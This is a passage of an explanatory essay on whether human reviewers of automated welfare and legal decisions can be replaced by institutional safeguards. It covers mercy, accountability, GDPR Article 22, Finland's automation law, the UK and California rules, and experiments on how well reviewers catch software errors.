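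Human decision-makers may not provide much individual justice either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports findings that simple decision trees with only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If so, most defendants would notice little difference between the judge and the tree. The judge's advantage would lie in the few cases where she noticed something unusual, and a model could get all of these wrong and still predict her decisions well overall.

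*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also describes a compromise in which a decision-maker normally follows a rule but may depart from it in certain types of case, or when the data are wrong or unusual. An agency could automate the normal cases and send the rest to staff. But software can only pick out cases by the data it has. A loan from a sister may look like wages on a bank statement, so the applicant would have to ask for a human reviewer. Binns warns that applying human judgment unevenly can produce inequities. If people must ask for it, those who know the system and write well are likely to get more of it.

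### Mercy and discretion

An official with discretion may choose between outcomes that the rules allow. Mercy is narrower and means treating someone more leniently than the rules require, out of compassion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Lipsky (1980) gave three reasons why public services keep leaving discretion to the staff who meet the public. Their work is often too complicated for detailed instructions. It also requires them to respond to the human side of a situation, because society wants its agencies to be compassionate as well as impartial. Finally, discretion gives staff self-respect and lets clients believe that the person in front of them can help, so both see the welfare state as more legitimate.

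Lipsky was critical of how staff use their discretion. Prison guards filed damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which could mean a dirty look. Boston judges sent more defendants to counselling and job training instead of prison than the programmes could take, and sometimes ignored the eligibility rules. This may well have helped the defendants, but it also spared the judges from choosing between jailing someone and letting him go unpunished. Lipsky argued that because staff have large caseloads and few resources, they mostly sort people into categories and process them in bulk.

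Zacka saw how this happens while volunteering for eight months as a receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. On his first day, the season for help with heating costs was starting, and the agency had stopped seeing people without appointments, so he had to turn them away. When a man with two screaming children shouted at him, Zacka stared at him blankly and said he was just doing his job. That afternoon, a case manager whose client had not turned up told Zacka to send her anyone he thought needed to be seen. He now had the power to make exceptions, but found he could still hide it by saying he was just doing his job.

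Zacka argues that the pressures of such work gradually narrow officials' moral outlook. Some become indifferent. Others concentrate on enforcing the rules or caring for clients, and overlook the job's other demands. He also thinks that how officials treat people matters as much as what those people receive. This does not always favour the human reviewer, since people who use an online form deal with something impersonal but avoid being humiliated in a crowded waiting room.

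Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, hold that mercy is central to a humane legal system and cannot be automated, even in principle. The first claim is open to dispute. Tasioulas notes that Kant considered mercy towards offenders a grave injustice except in very narrow circumstances, and that Bentham and Hegel were about as sceptical. A merciful official helps the applicant who moves her but may not help another in the same position.

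An agency could make its rules more generous, for example by ignoring deposits below R1,000. This would help far more people than a few kind officials could, but it would not be mercy, because a woman with a deposit of R1,001 would still lose her grant however desperate she was. A hardship panel could help her, since its members can feel compassion and act on it. But the panel would see only people who applied, and would probably not handle something as small as a missed appointment that someone else could use.

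### A judge who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a defence of human judgment that would hold even if machines became better at avoiding errors. They base it on democratic equality, arguing that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be vulnerable to the effects of such decisions. A juror could one day stand trial, which gives her reason to think "there but for the grace of God". They call this role-reversibility, and conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

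Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves. Human judges may need it, but a system with AI judges might achieve the same ends by other means. Whether it could depends on the purpose of role-reversibility. If the purpose is to make decision-makers take the harm of a wrongful refusal seriously, an agency could pursue it by requiring stronger evidence for a refusal than for an award. If the purpose is that nobody should be subject to a decision-maker who can never be subject to one in return, no such rule will do.

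The argument is also weaker outside juries. A benefits officer could lose her job and need a grant, but if her post is secure, she is less likely than a juror drawn from the public to imagine that happening. An agency could restore some role-reversibility by putting lay members, including former claimants, on its appeal panels. It could also let the public approve a system before use, as Green proposes, because the people who approved it might later depend on it. However, those people would be judging a rule and would never face the particular person it harmed.

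### Early notice of faults

Reviewers can discover that a system is going wrong before its decisions take effect. Zacka observes that putting a policy into practice reveals problems its makers could not have foreseen, and the staff who handle cases are usually the first to encounter them. A reviewer who sees three applicants in a week refused because of a neighbour's money may suspect that the rule is at fault.

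She may not report it, though. Lipsky found that overworked staff invent shortcuts their managers have not approved, so they may have reason to avoid scrutiny. Managers may also ignore what they hear, as they did when staff warned about Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that automatically raised debts against people on benefits.

An institution can look for patterns that no single reviewer could see, such as the 800 wrong decisions about shared bank accounts in the earlier invented example. If only 10 per cent of the people affected complained, the agency would receive 80 complaints. An analyst who sorted them by cause would probably notice the pattern.

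But people complain only after they have been harmed, and some groups rarely complain, so auditors may not know to sample their cases. An agency that no longer employs reviewers could catch some of these problems by having a few experienced staff work through live cases every week and report what they find.

### Refusing an order

An organisation that relies on many people cannot easily do something that many of them refuse to do. Lipsky lists ways staff withhold cooperation, including staying away, resigning, doing the minimum, and using their unions and employment rights. Staff can also ignore a tool they distrust. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted software for predicting reoffending, notes that people with discretion may choose not to engage with an algorithm at all.

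Suppose a minister secretly orders an agency to refuse grants to people in districts that voted against the government. If n people must help to carry out the order, and each independently has a probability q of refusing or exposing it, then:

chance that at least one refuses = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each of 52 reviewers independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is 93 per cent. If the order needs only three engineers to change the software, that chance falls to 14 per cent. The real difference may be smaller, because colleagues often obey or resist together and a minister can choose loyal staff. A lone reviewer who refuses also protects only her own share of the cases unless she makes the order public. Even so, automation concentrates power, because fewer people have to agree before an order takes effect.

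The same power can obstruct lawful policies. Lipsky's examples include teachers who do not believe in a programme for disadvantaged children, and police officers who resist a rule ending arrests for alcoholism. An elected government has good reason to want staff to follow such instructions. *Ghosting the Machine* likewise notes that people can correct an algorithm's bias, but can also follow its advice selectively and so harm people who already face discrimination.

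Courts can replace some of this protection. A judge can declare an order unlawful for everybody, which no reviewer can do, but usually only after the order has harmed people and someone has sued. An agency could also require several independent officials to approve any change to its software. With ten officials and the same 5 per cent chance that each refuses, the probability of at least one refusal rises to 40 per cent. But a determined government can repeal that rule, whereas it will need many reviewers for as long as only people can do their work. Once software can do it, that practical dependence disappears, and the institutional mechanisms do not restore it.

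### A named person open to discipline

When a reviewer signs a decision, the applicant knows whom to complain about and the agency knows whom to discipline. Personal responsibility of this kind is very important in some legal systems. Finland's constitution, for example, makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their acts. When an automated system makes the decision, no one signs for it unless the agency appoints someone to do so.

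An institution could publicly name a senior official responsible for each system and give that person the authority to change it or switch it off. This may improve on what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", because it places blame on someone with more control over the system. A senior official who approved a faulty income check would have a weaker excuse than the operator who had to use it. The official could not reasonably face discipline for each of a million decisions, but could for failing to test the system or ignoring complaints.

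### Whether blaming the organisation leaves a gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official by what she contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused her. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have contributed little, and blaming the whole organisation, because that makes no distinction between the official who designed a harmful policy and the one who opposed it.

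In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that changes its own rules through experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Blaming them would then be unfair, and there would be nobody else to blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

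His argument applies to fewer systems than people sometimes suppose. In the South African income check, people chose a rule under which any deposit, including a loan, could count as income; the system did not learn this from experience. Even when a system does learn, managers choose to use it without knowing how it will behave, and they may deserve blame for taking that risk.

Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a different answer in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with judgments that differ from those of its members. Suppose a panel of three must refuse a grant if the money in the applicant's account was hers and was income, not a loan. The members disagree:

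| | The money was hers | It was income | Would refuse the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each question and then applies the rule, it refuses the grant, even though two of its three members would have paid it. The refusal is therefore the panel's own decision. List and Pettit hold that people can blame such a group if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the evidence about its options, and has the control to choose between them. They would blame the group in addition to any members who deserve it. Otherwise people could organise themselves so that together they did great harm but each had an excuse.

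This closes much of Matthias's gap, since an agency can investigate, limit or stop using its software. It works less well where several organisations share a decision. In South Africa, the department, the agency and the commercial banks could each blame the others, recreating the problem of many hands among organisations instead of officials. Punishment is also awkward, because a fine on a public agency comes out of public money and may leave less for the people the agency wronged.

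Tasioulas would still see a loss even if nobody escaped blame. He writes that the issue is less a responsibility gap than the absence of the kind of responsibility a judge takes for a decision about one person. List and Pettit can tell the woman with R700 whom to blame, but an organisation that accepts blame for its system has still not considered her case. An appeal hearing can do that, so Tasioulas's point is a reason to keep human appeals even when the organisation takes responsibility. It is a weaker reason to have a person approve every decision, because most applicants do not dispute the result.

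### When the reviewer is there in name only

All these arguments assume a reviewer who can do the job. A nominal reviewer cannot make an exception or show mercy, and any reasons she gives will be the software's. Green's objection that human oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt is strongest when the reviewer is nominal. On this view, applicants would lose almost nothing if an agency removed its nominal reviewers, and the agency would at least be honest about how it made decisions.

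Green is right about most of the functions, but not all. Even without the authority to change a decision, a reviewer with two minutes per file may notice that something is wrong and tell a journalist. She can also refuse to sign, and even if her signature is a formality, a government that needs 52 signatures is more exposed to refusals than one that needs three.

Tasioulas replies more broadly to the complaint that real judges often fall short of the ideal. He argues that human judgment has value because it at least offers the possibility of achieving the ideal, which an AI judge does not. This is little comfort to someone whom a nominal reviewer has just refused. The possibility matters to an agency choosing what to reform, because the agency can give an existing reviewer more time and authority, but it matters very little if the agency doesn't intend to do so.

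The table compares institutions with a reviewer who has the time, information and authority to do the job. "Replaceable" means an institution could perform the function about as well without a human deciding each case.

| What the reviewer provides | Closest institutional replacement | If humans hear appeals | If no human reviews any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Software that records the rule it applied | Replaceable for fixed rules, partly for systems that learn | Replaceable for fixed rules, partly for systems that learn |
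| Someone to question about the case | Appeal hearing | Partly replaceable | Not replaceable |
| Judgment of unforeseen circumstances | Hardship clause, and appeals that accept new evidence | Partly replaceable | Not replaceable |
| Mercy | Hardship panel | Partly replaceable | Not replaceable |
| A judge who could be judged | Lay members on appeal panels | Partly replaceable | Not replaceable, unless Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right |
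| Early notice of faults | Analysis of complaints, and audits | Partly replaceable | Partly replaceable |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Courts | Partly replaceable | Partly replaceable |
| Leaders' dependence on many people | Several officials must approve changes | Not replaceable | Not replaceable |
| A named person open to discipline | Senior official responsible for the system | Replaceable | Replaceable |

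## Laws that allow decisions without a human in each case

Laws in several countries let agencies make decisions without a human reviewing each case if they provide certain safeguards instead. Legislators had to settle practical questions that Mashaw and Green could leave open, such as which decisions software may make alone and who is punished for a mistake. The best-known of these laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied to companies and governments since May 2018.

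### The European restriction

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives software that refuses an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

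Software may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions need only contain "suitable measures" to protect people. According to the preamble, these should include human intervention, but the preamble is not binding in the way an article is. Welfare agencies usually need such a law, because they have no contract with applicants, and consent means little when an applicant needs the benefit. National parliaments therefore choose most of the safeguards that replace a human reviewer in government decisions.

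Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions or merely lets people object to them. Under the second reading, an organisation can automate every decision until someone objects. Europe's data protection authorities treated the article as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines, though up to half of the member states did not. The authorities also wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token review". An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by employing a nominal reviewer, but someone outside the organisation has to find out that the reviewer does little.

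In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice agreed that the article is a prohibition. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

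The ruling helps with the problem of many hands among organisations. In South Africa, commercial banks check applicants' incomes for the grants agency. Under the European rule, a bank whose result largely determined a refusal might have to answer for it alongside the agency. But "draws strongly" is an imprecise threshold. A lender that follows a score in nearly every case clearly meets it, while one that also considers pay slips and sometimes disagrees with the score may not.

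In February 2025, as Rijo explains, the court added that organisations must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person. They cannot refuse by citing a trade secret, but must submit that claim to an authority or court. An applicant can therefore get reasons for the decision in her own case even if no human considered it. Uber received an €825 million fine for breaches involving automated decisions.

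In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposed wording lists when organisations may use solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a person's right. It also clarifies that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This would remove the objection that a bank doesn't need to automate loan decisions if its staff could make them. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that they must now negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

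### Finland's law step by step

Finnish agencies automated decisions for years before any statute clearly authorised them to. In 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman, who checks whether officials obey the law, found that the tax authority lacked a sufficient legal basis for automating decisions. Parliament responded with general rules that took effect in May 2023.

An agency must first determine whether a type of decision needs case-by-case judgment. If it does, an official has to exercise that judgment, although software may then complete the decision. A computer can check whether an applicant has reached a minimum age, but it cannot apply a test of "reasonable" expenses unless an official has already assessed them. Telling these two kinds of question apart also takes judgment. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, note that it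 can be hard to tell whether a law's wording leaves discretion, and that designers may build their own choices into the rules.

Officials write down every rule the software will apply. This excludes systems that learn their rules from data, though agencies may use such systems to assist staff. The documentation must be clear enough to prove that the rules are lawful and to show how the agency has prevented unlawful discrimination. The agency must also test the system, record who is responsible for each task, monitor the quality of decisions and correct faults.

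Before the system goes live, the agency makes and publishes a formal deployment decision that sets out the legal basis. The patent and registration office, PRH, publishes its deployment decisions in Finnish and Swedish. Agencies had 18 months to make older systems comply, according to Traficom, the transport and communications agency. A deployment decision resembles the written justification that Green proposed, except that the agency approves its own system.

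Each automated decision must include a notice that software made it. The recipient can ask for a free review, and an official must normally handle the request. A separate law, in force since January 2024, allows the tax authority and Customs to automate some reviews too. Customs may use this exception to approve requests. An applicant whose request is approved has little reason to want a human to handle it.

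If Finnish law excluded loans and other people's money from income, South Africa's income check would probably fail at the first step, because someone would have to judge what each deposit was. If parliament instead defined income as any deposit, software could apply the definition without judgment, and the tests would confirm that it did so correctly. The woman with R700 in her account could insist on a human review, but the official would have to follow the same definition. Finland's safeguards are much better at catching software that misapplies a law than at correcting a harsh law.

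The Social Insurance Institution, Kela, publishes a list of the decisions it automates. The list includes awards of child benefit and maternity grants, and some refusals. Kela automatically refuses social assistance, the benefit of last resort, when the applicant has not sent bank statements and nothing else in the case prevents automation. It also automatically cancels certain benefits when someone does not answer a request for information.

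Kela automates decisions only where the issues are "completely indisputable". Even when a bank statement is indisputably missing, the reason may be unclear. A case reviewer might phone the applicant and learn that she was in hospital. After an automated refusal, she must read the decision and challenge it herself, which is harder for the people who struggled to send the statement.

The Finnish rules also do not cover software that only prepares decisions. PRH explains that if an officer verifies and finalises a draft, the decision is not automated under the procedure act. This is reasonable when the officer examines the draft properly. But an agency whose officers approve every draft without reading it could avoid publishing a deployment decision or telling people about the software. Article 22 might still apply there, because the review would be nominal.

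### Personal responsibility under section 118

Finland's hardest problem was that its constitution assumes human decision-makers. Section 118 makes officials personally responsible for what they do and lets a person whose rights an official has violated seek both the official's punishment and compensation. If software refuses an application, no official has performed an act that a court can easily examine.

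Agencies first tried to solve this by naming a senior person. The immigration service proposed to make only its manager liable, and the tax authority assigned liability to "process owners". Mäntylä and colleagues report that Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee considered the immigration service's solution formal and artificial. The ombudsman objected to the tax authority's arrangement on similar grounds. A manager might not have written the rules or tested the software, so holding her liable could be as arbitrary as blaming the software's operator.

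The 2023 law instead assigns responsibility by task, which is more precise than blaming one manager. The agency's records must identify who is responsible for preparing the system, approving it and checking its quality. Employees who do this work but are not civil servants carry similar criminal liability. If a rule wrongly counted loans as income, an investigator could look up who had confirmed that the rule was lawful and who had tested it.

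In November 2025 Finland's parliament approved changes that would allow Kela to replace the names of claims specialists on benefit decisions with contact details for customer service. Kela (2025) said that staff had faced threats and harassment, and that customers would still be able to find out who had decided their case. The specialist remains legally responsible, but an applicant who wants to question her would first have to ask for her name.

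### Hirvonen's objection to personal sanctions

The legal scholar Hanne Hirvonen worries that the threat of punishment will discourage officials from admitting mistakes. She compared the Finnish bill with research on safety in fields such as aviation, medicine and the railways. In one railway study, frontline staff were reluctant to report incidents to their superiors, and nearly all operational staff wanted to keep a confidential reporting system. Punishing one person can also end an inquiry before anyone has examined the design of the system or the pressure on its staff.

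Safety researchers propose a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but are still held accountable for wilful misconduct and gross negligence. EU law already applies this principle to reports of safety incidents in civil aviation. Hirvonen's evidence comes from other industries, so it does not show that Finnish officials have concealed faults in software. But benefits agencies need the same kind of information as airlines, because many errors are visible only to the people who build or maintain the system.

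Silence may do more damage in an automated agency, where fewer staff may know about a fault. Suppose three engineers know about a faulty rule, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 66 per cent. If fear of prosecution cuts each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 27 per cent. If 52 case reviewers knew about the fault and felt the same fear, that chance would still exceed 99 per cent. Real colleagues influence one another, but the comparison suggests that an agency with few informed staff should be especially careful not to frighten them.

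Hirvonen would keep personal responsibility, which she thinks is compatible with learning from mistakes as long as only serious misconduct leads to criminal punishment. Clear duties may protect staff, since an engineer who has done what the law requires is harder to blame unfairly. But she suspects that liability could remain mostly symbolic, because the problem of many hands may prevent a prosecutor from proving who caused the harm.

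### Other European designs

Finland's neighbours and other European countries have chosen quite different rules, even where the GDPR applies to them all.

| Country | When software may decide alone | Systems that learn from data | Main route to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | No case-by-case judgment is needed | Excluded | Request for review, with tax and customs exceptions |
| Sweden | A general clause permits automated decisions | No specific rule | Ordinary appeal |
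| Germany | Another legal provision permits it and there is no discretion | Not excluded | Ordinary objection or court action |
| France | The agency can explain the decision and uses no sensitive data | Excluded if the agency does not control changes to the rules | Administrative appeal, then a judge |
| Hungary | No discretion, complete data and no opposing party | Excluded in practice by the ban on discretion | Request for the full procedure |
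| UK | Generally permitted, with restrictions on sensitive data | Permitted | Request for human intervention |

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, adds automated procedure to the ways an agency may make a decision. It contains no special requirement to test the software or publish the decision to deploy it, which makes automation easy to introduce. People must rely on the general rules about giving reasons, correcting mistakes and hearing appeals. Those rules mostly help after a person notices a problem with her own case, and they do not oblige the agency to look for faults in advance.

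German law is stricter than Finnish law about which decisions may be automated, but less strict about the technology. Section 35a of Germany's procedure act permits full automation only where another legal provision allows it and officials have no discretion. Mäntylä and colleagues observe that a German system may learn from data, which could make it less predictable than a Finnish one. As a useful safeguard for unusual cases, the agency must consider relevant facts that an applicant supplies and the automated process would miss. Under this rule, the woman with R700 could explain before the decision whose money it was, provided the form had room for her explanation and the agency sent it to someone who could assess it.

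In France, the Constitutional Council approved automated administrative decisions in June 2018 on several conditions. The decision must mention the algorithm, and the agency must explain the algorithm's main features on request. The person affected must be able to appeal within the administration and then to a judge, who can require the agency to disclose how the algorithm works. An algorithm may not decide alone if it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The agency must also be able to explain in detail how it treated the person, so it cannot rely solely on a system that revises its own rules outside the agency's control.

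The French conditions come closest to protecting what Tasioulas called answerability, because the agency must understand its system well enough to defend a particular result. Buying accurate software is not enough. But the agency still gives its explanation after the decision, and an official who can describe how the algorithm treated someone may not have considered whether that treatment was fair.

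In Hungary, according to Mäntylä and colleagues, an automatic decision must come within 24 hours, while the full procedure, which involves a human, can take 60 days. An applicant who dislikes the automatic decision has five days to ask the authority to re-examine her application in full. This works well for someone who needs a certificate quickly and gets it, but five days is very short for someone who has to find out why the software rejected her application and gather evidence.

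### The UK's change of approach

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations generally no longer need a contract, consent or special legal authority before letting software make a significant decision, though they need an additional justification if they use sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rijo (2026), in *Data (Use and Access) Act*.

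The person can therefore obtain a human reviewer after the decision but usually has no right to one before it. The ICO, the data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) that reviewers should have the authority to change the decision, access to the data behind it and enough training to understand the system's limits. They should also consider new evidence. An organisation cannot satisfy the rule by spot-checking its decisions, because the person affected must be able to start the review herself.

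The ICO's draft also recommends looking for a fault in the software if reviewers regularly change the decisions that people challenge. Mashaw would have approved of using mistakes in individual cases to check the system. Organisations have a month to act on a request, and up to two months more if it is complex. A month may be acceptable for a rejected credit card application, but it is a long time for a family without an income.

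The ICO published the draft in March 2026 and intends it to inform a later statutory code (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so organisations have had to follow the new law for months without final guidance.

Much depends on how the regulator defines the law's basic terms. The law firm Wiggin points out that the draft defines "decision" broadly. This could bring some credit scores within the rules, though British courts do not have to follow the *SCHUFA* judgment. But according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the draft excludes systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as software that accepts or declines payment cards by type. Finland takes almost the opposite approach. It allows software to decide alone only if the software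 follows fixed rules, and it regulates that software closely. If the draft's exclusion extended to benefits, someone refused because of a simple income limit might have to rely on an ordinary appeal instead of the law's safeguards.

Organisations can also avoid the safeguards by involving a human. Only 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported making automated decisions in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO suggests that many organisations describe their software as decision support because they retain some human involvement. That description is accurate only if the involvement is meaningful, and a survey of businesses is unlikely to show whether it is.

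The Act lets ministers specify, in regulations approved by Parliament, when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could require reviewers to have enough time and authority, or decide that a brief check is enough. The Act already sets a low standard for the intelligence services. A decision falls outside the rules on entirely automated processing if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a reviewer could meet the standard without opening a file.

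### Corroboration in California

Some legislators outside Europe have also tried to define the human's role. Canada's directive on automated decisions bases the safeguards on an impact assessment, and Australia has been working on reforms since Robodebt. California's SB 947, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires a human to corroborate the automated system's output in employers' decisions.

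Corroborating a conclusion means finding other evidence that supports it, so a signature is not enough. If software reports that a delivery driver has falsified his hours, a manager can approve the report by reading it and agreeing, but to corroborate it she would need other evidence, such as building records or the driver's own account. Requiring corroboration responds to Green's complaint that laws demand "meaningful" human input without defining it, since an inspector can ask the manager what other evidence she used.

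The requirement also protects people who would never have asked for a review. In the earlier invented example, spending five minutes on each of a million decisions took about 83,000 hours a year. If only 2 per cent of people requested human intervention under a law like the UK's, spending half an hour on each request would take the agency 10,000 hours. Those reviews could be far more careful, but nobody would review the other 980,000 decisions. Properly corroborating a software report would often take longer than five minutes, so a busy employer would be tempted to treat the report as proof and look only for evidence that agreed with it.

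## Experiments on reviewers and on institutional safeguards

Laws that promise human review before or after a decision assume that the reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers can test this in experiments, where they know which of the software's answers are mistakes. They have also tested whether people work more carefully when they expect to be held accountable for their decisions, and whether the public accepts a decision more readily if the organisation offers an appeal, an audit or an overseer.

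### How many errors reviewers catch

Some earlier experiments were discouraging. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions with and without a risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants anchored on the score, which in some conditions widened the racial disparity in their decisions. Expertise may not prevent this reliance. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, and even experienced radiologists were susceptible.

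Untrained people did better at checking face recognition software in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026). Such software reports a match when two photographs are similar enough, so a stricter setting produces fewer false matches. At the strictest setting, reviewers caught about 80 per cent of the remaining false matches. These were harder to catch than those at looser settings, presumably because the faces looked more alike. Reviewers' success also varied between programs with similar error rates, so an agency cannot tell from a program's accuracy how well its staff will oversee it.

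A catch rate alone can be misleading, since a reviewer who rejected every match would catch all the false ones. Psychologists therefore measure how well people distinguish the two kinds of match with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(share of false matches rejected) − z(share of true matches rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and someone who only guesses has a d′ of zero. The reviewers' d′ was about 1. Since z is 0.84 for a share of 80 per cent, the second term must be about −0.16, which means that they would reject roughly 44 per cent of true matches. As a rough estimate from these rounded figures, if 1,000 reported matches included 50 false ones, the reviewers would stop 40 of them but also reject about 415 of the 950 true ones. Police might accept this, because arresting the wrong person is worse than losing a lead. But a benefits agency that used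 the software to confirm applicants' identities would turn away hundreds of genuine applicants.

Software can also help reviewers check evidence. *Default judgments* are rulings for one side because the other has not responded, so in debt cases nobody challenges the creditor's documents unless a court official does. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether filings met the legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant that cited the relevant evidence. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, or 6 per cent, which implies an increase from about 88 to about 94 per cent. It eliminated nearly half of the errors and cut the time needed to check each requirement by over 25 per cent. The improvement is especially valuable in these cases because debtors who ignore a lawsuit, like applicants who never appeal, depend on someone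 else to notice mistakes.

The form of the assistance may matter. Spatola reports that, in his experiments, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When a system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it missed even obvious errors. His summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) examined whether reviewers would prevent discrimination. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. It then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to act as employers or lenders, with the first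 group as applicants. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant did more sums or repaid more money.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw those from a "generic" program that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Although the researchers told them that relying on the generic program could lead them to discriminate, the professionals followed it as readily as the fair one.

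Without software, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair program this tendency disappeared, and with the generic program they discriminated against women and Italians. They did not follow either program closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. The organisation's choice of program therefore affected who got the job or loan even though a human decided every case. This supports the argument for examining systems, but the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant and never met any of them. Those interviewed afterwards thought their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do.

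### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence for case reviewers comes from an accident at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each report from 1 to 20. It used government records to estimate how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home and how likely someone was to report the family again. If the removal score for any child was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

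A technical fault then gave the software some wrong inputs. For example, database queries returned zeros instead of information about the family. Researchers could not ethically have shown workers wrong scores about real children on purpose, but the fault allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to compare the scores workers saw with the scores the software should have produced. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

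The workers did use the software. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

They also departed from it when it was wrong:

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports that the software labelled mandatory | 66% |
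| Reports that it labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers were about as likely to investigate a high-risk report when its displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the software labelled it mandatory. The services the county later offered suggest that the workers had good reasons. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, but to only 15 per cent of the others.

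The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these families about as often as others with the same displayed score. The 57 per cent in the table is also higher than the overall rate of 45 per cent, although many of the families with a mistaken label may have had a correct score only slightly below the threshold. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study that found a different imbalance among judges in Maryland, who received some sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human errors. The judges discounted those that were too harsh but tended to accept those that were too lenient for violent offences. An agency should therefore measure separately how often its reviewers catch errors in each direction.

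A correct score in this study is only the estimate the software would have calculated without the fault, so agreeing with it does not prove that a worker made the right decision about a child. The study was also retrospective and could not isolate why the workers did well. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could open the original records, had time to inspect them, and had learned to make decisions before the software existed. They question whether people hired later would do as well. An agency that relies on its reviewers' experience may lose this safeguard gradually as they retire, even if its procedures stay the same.

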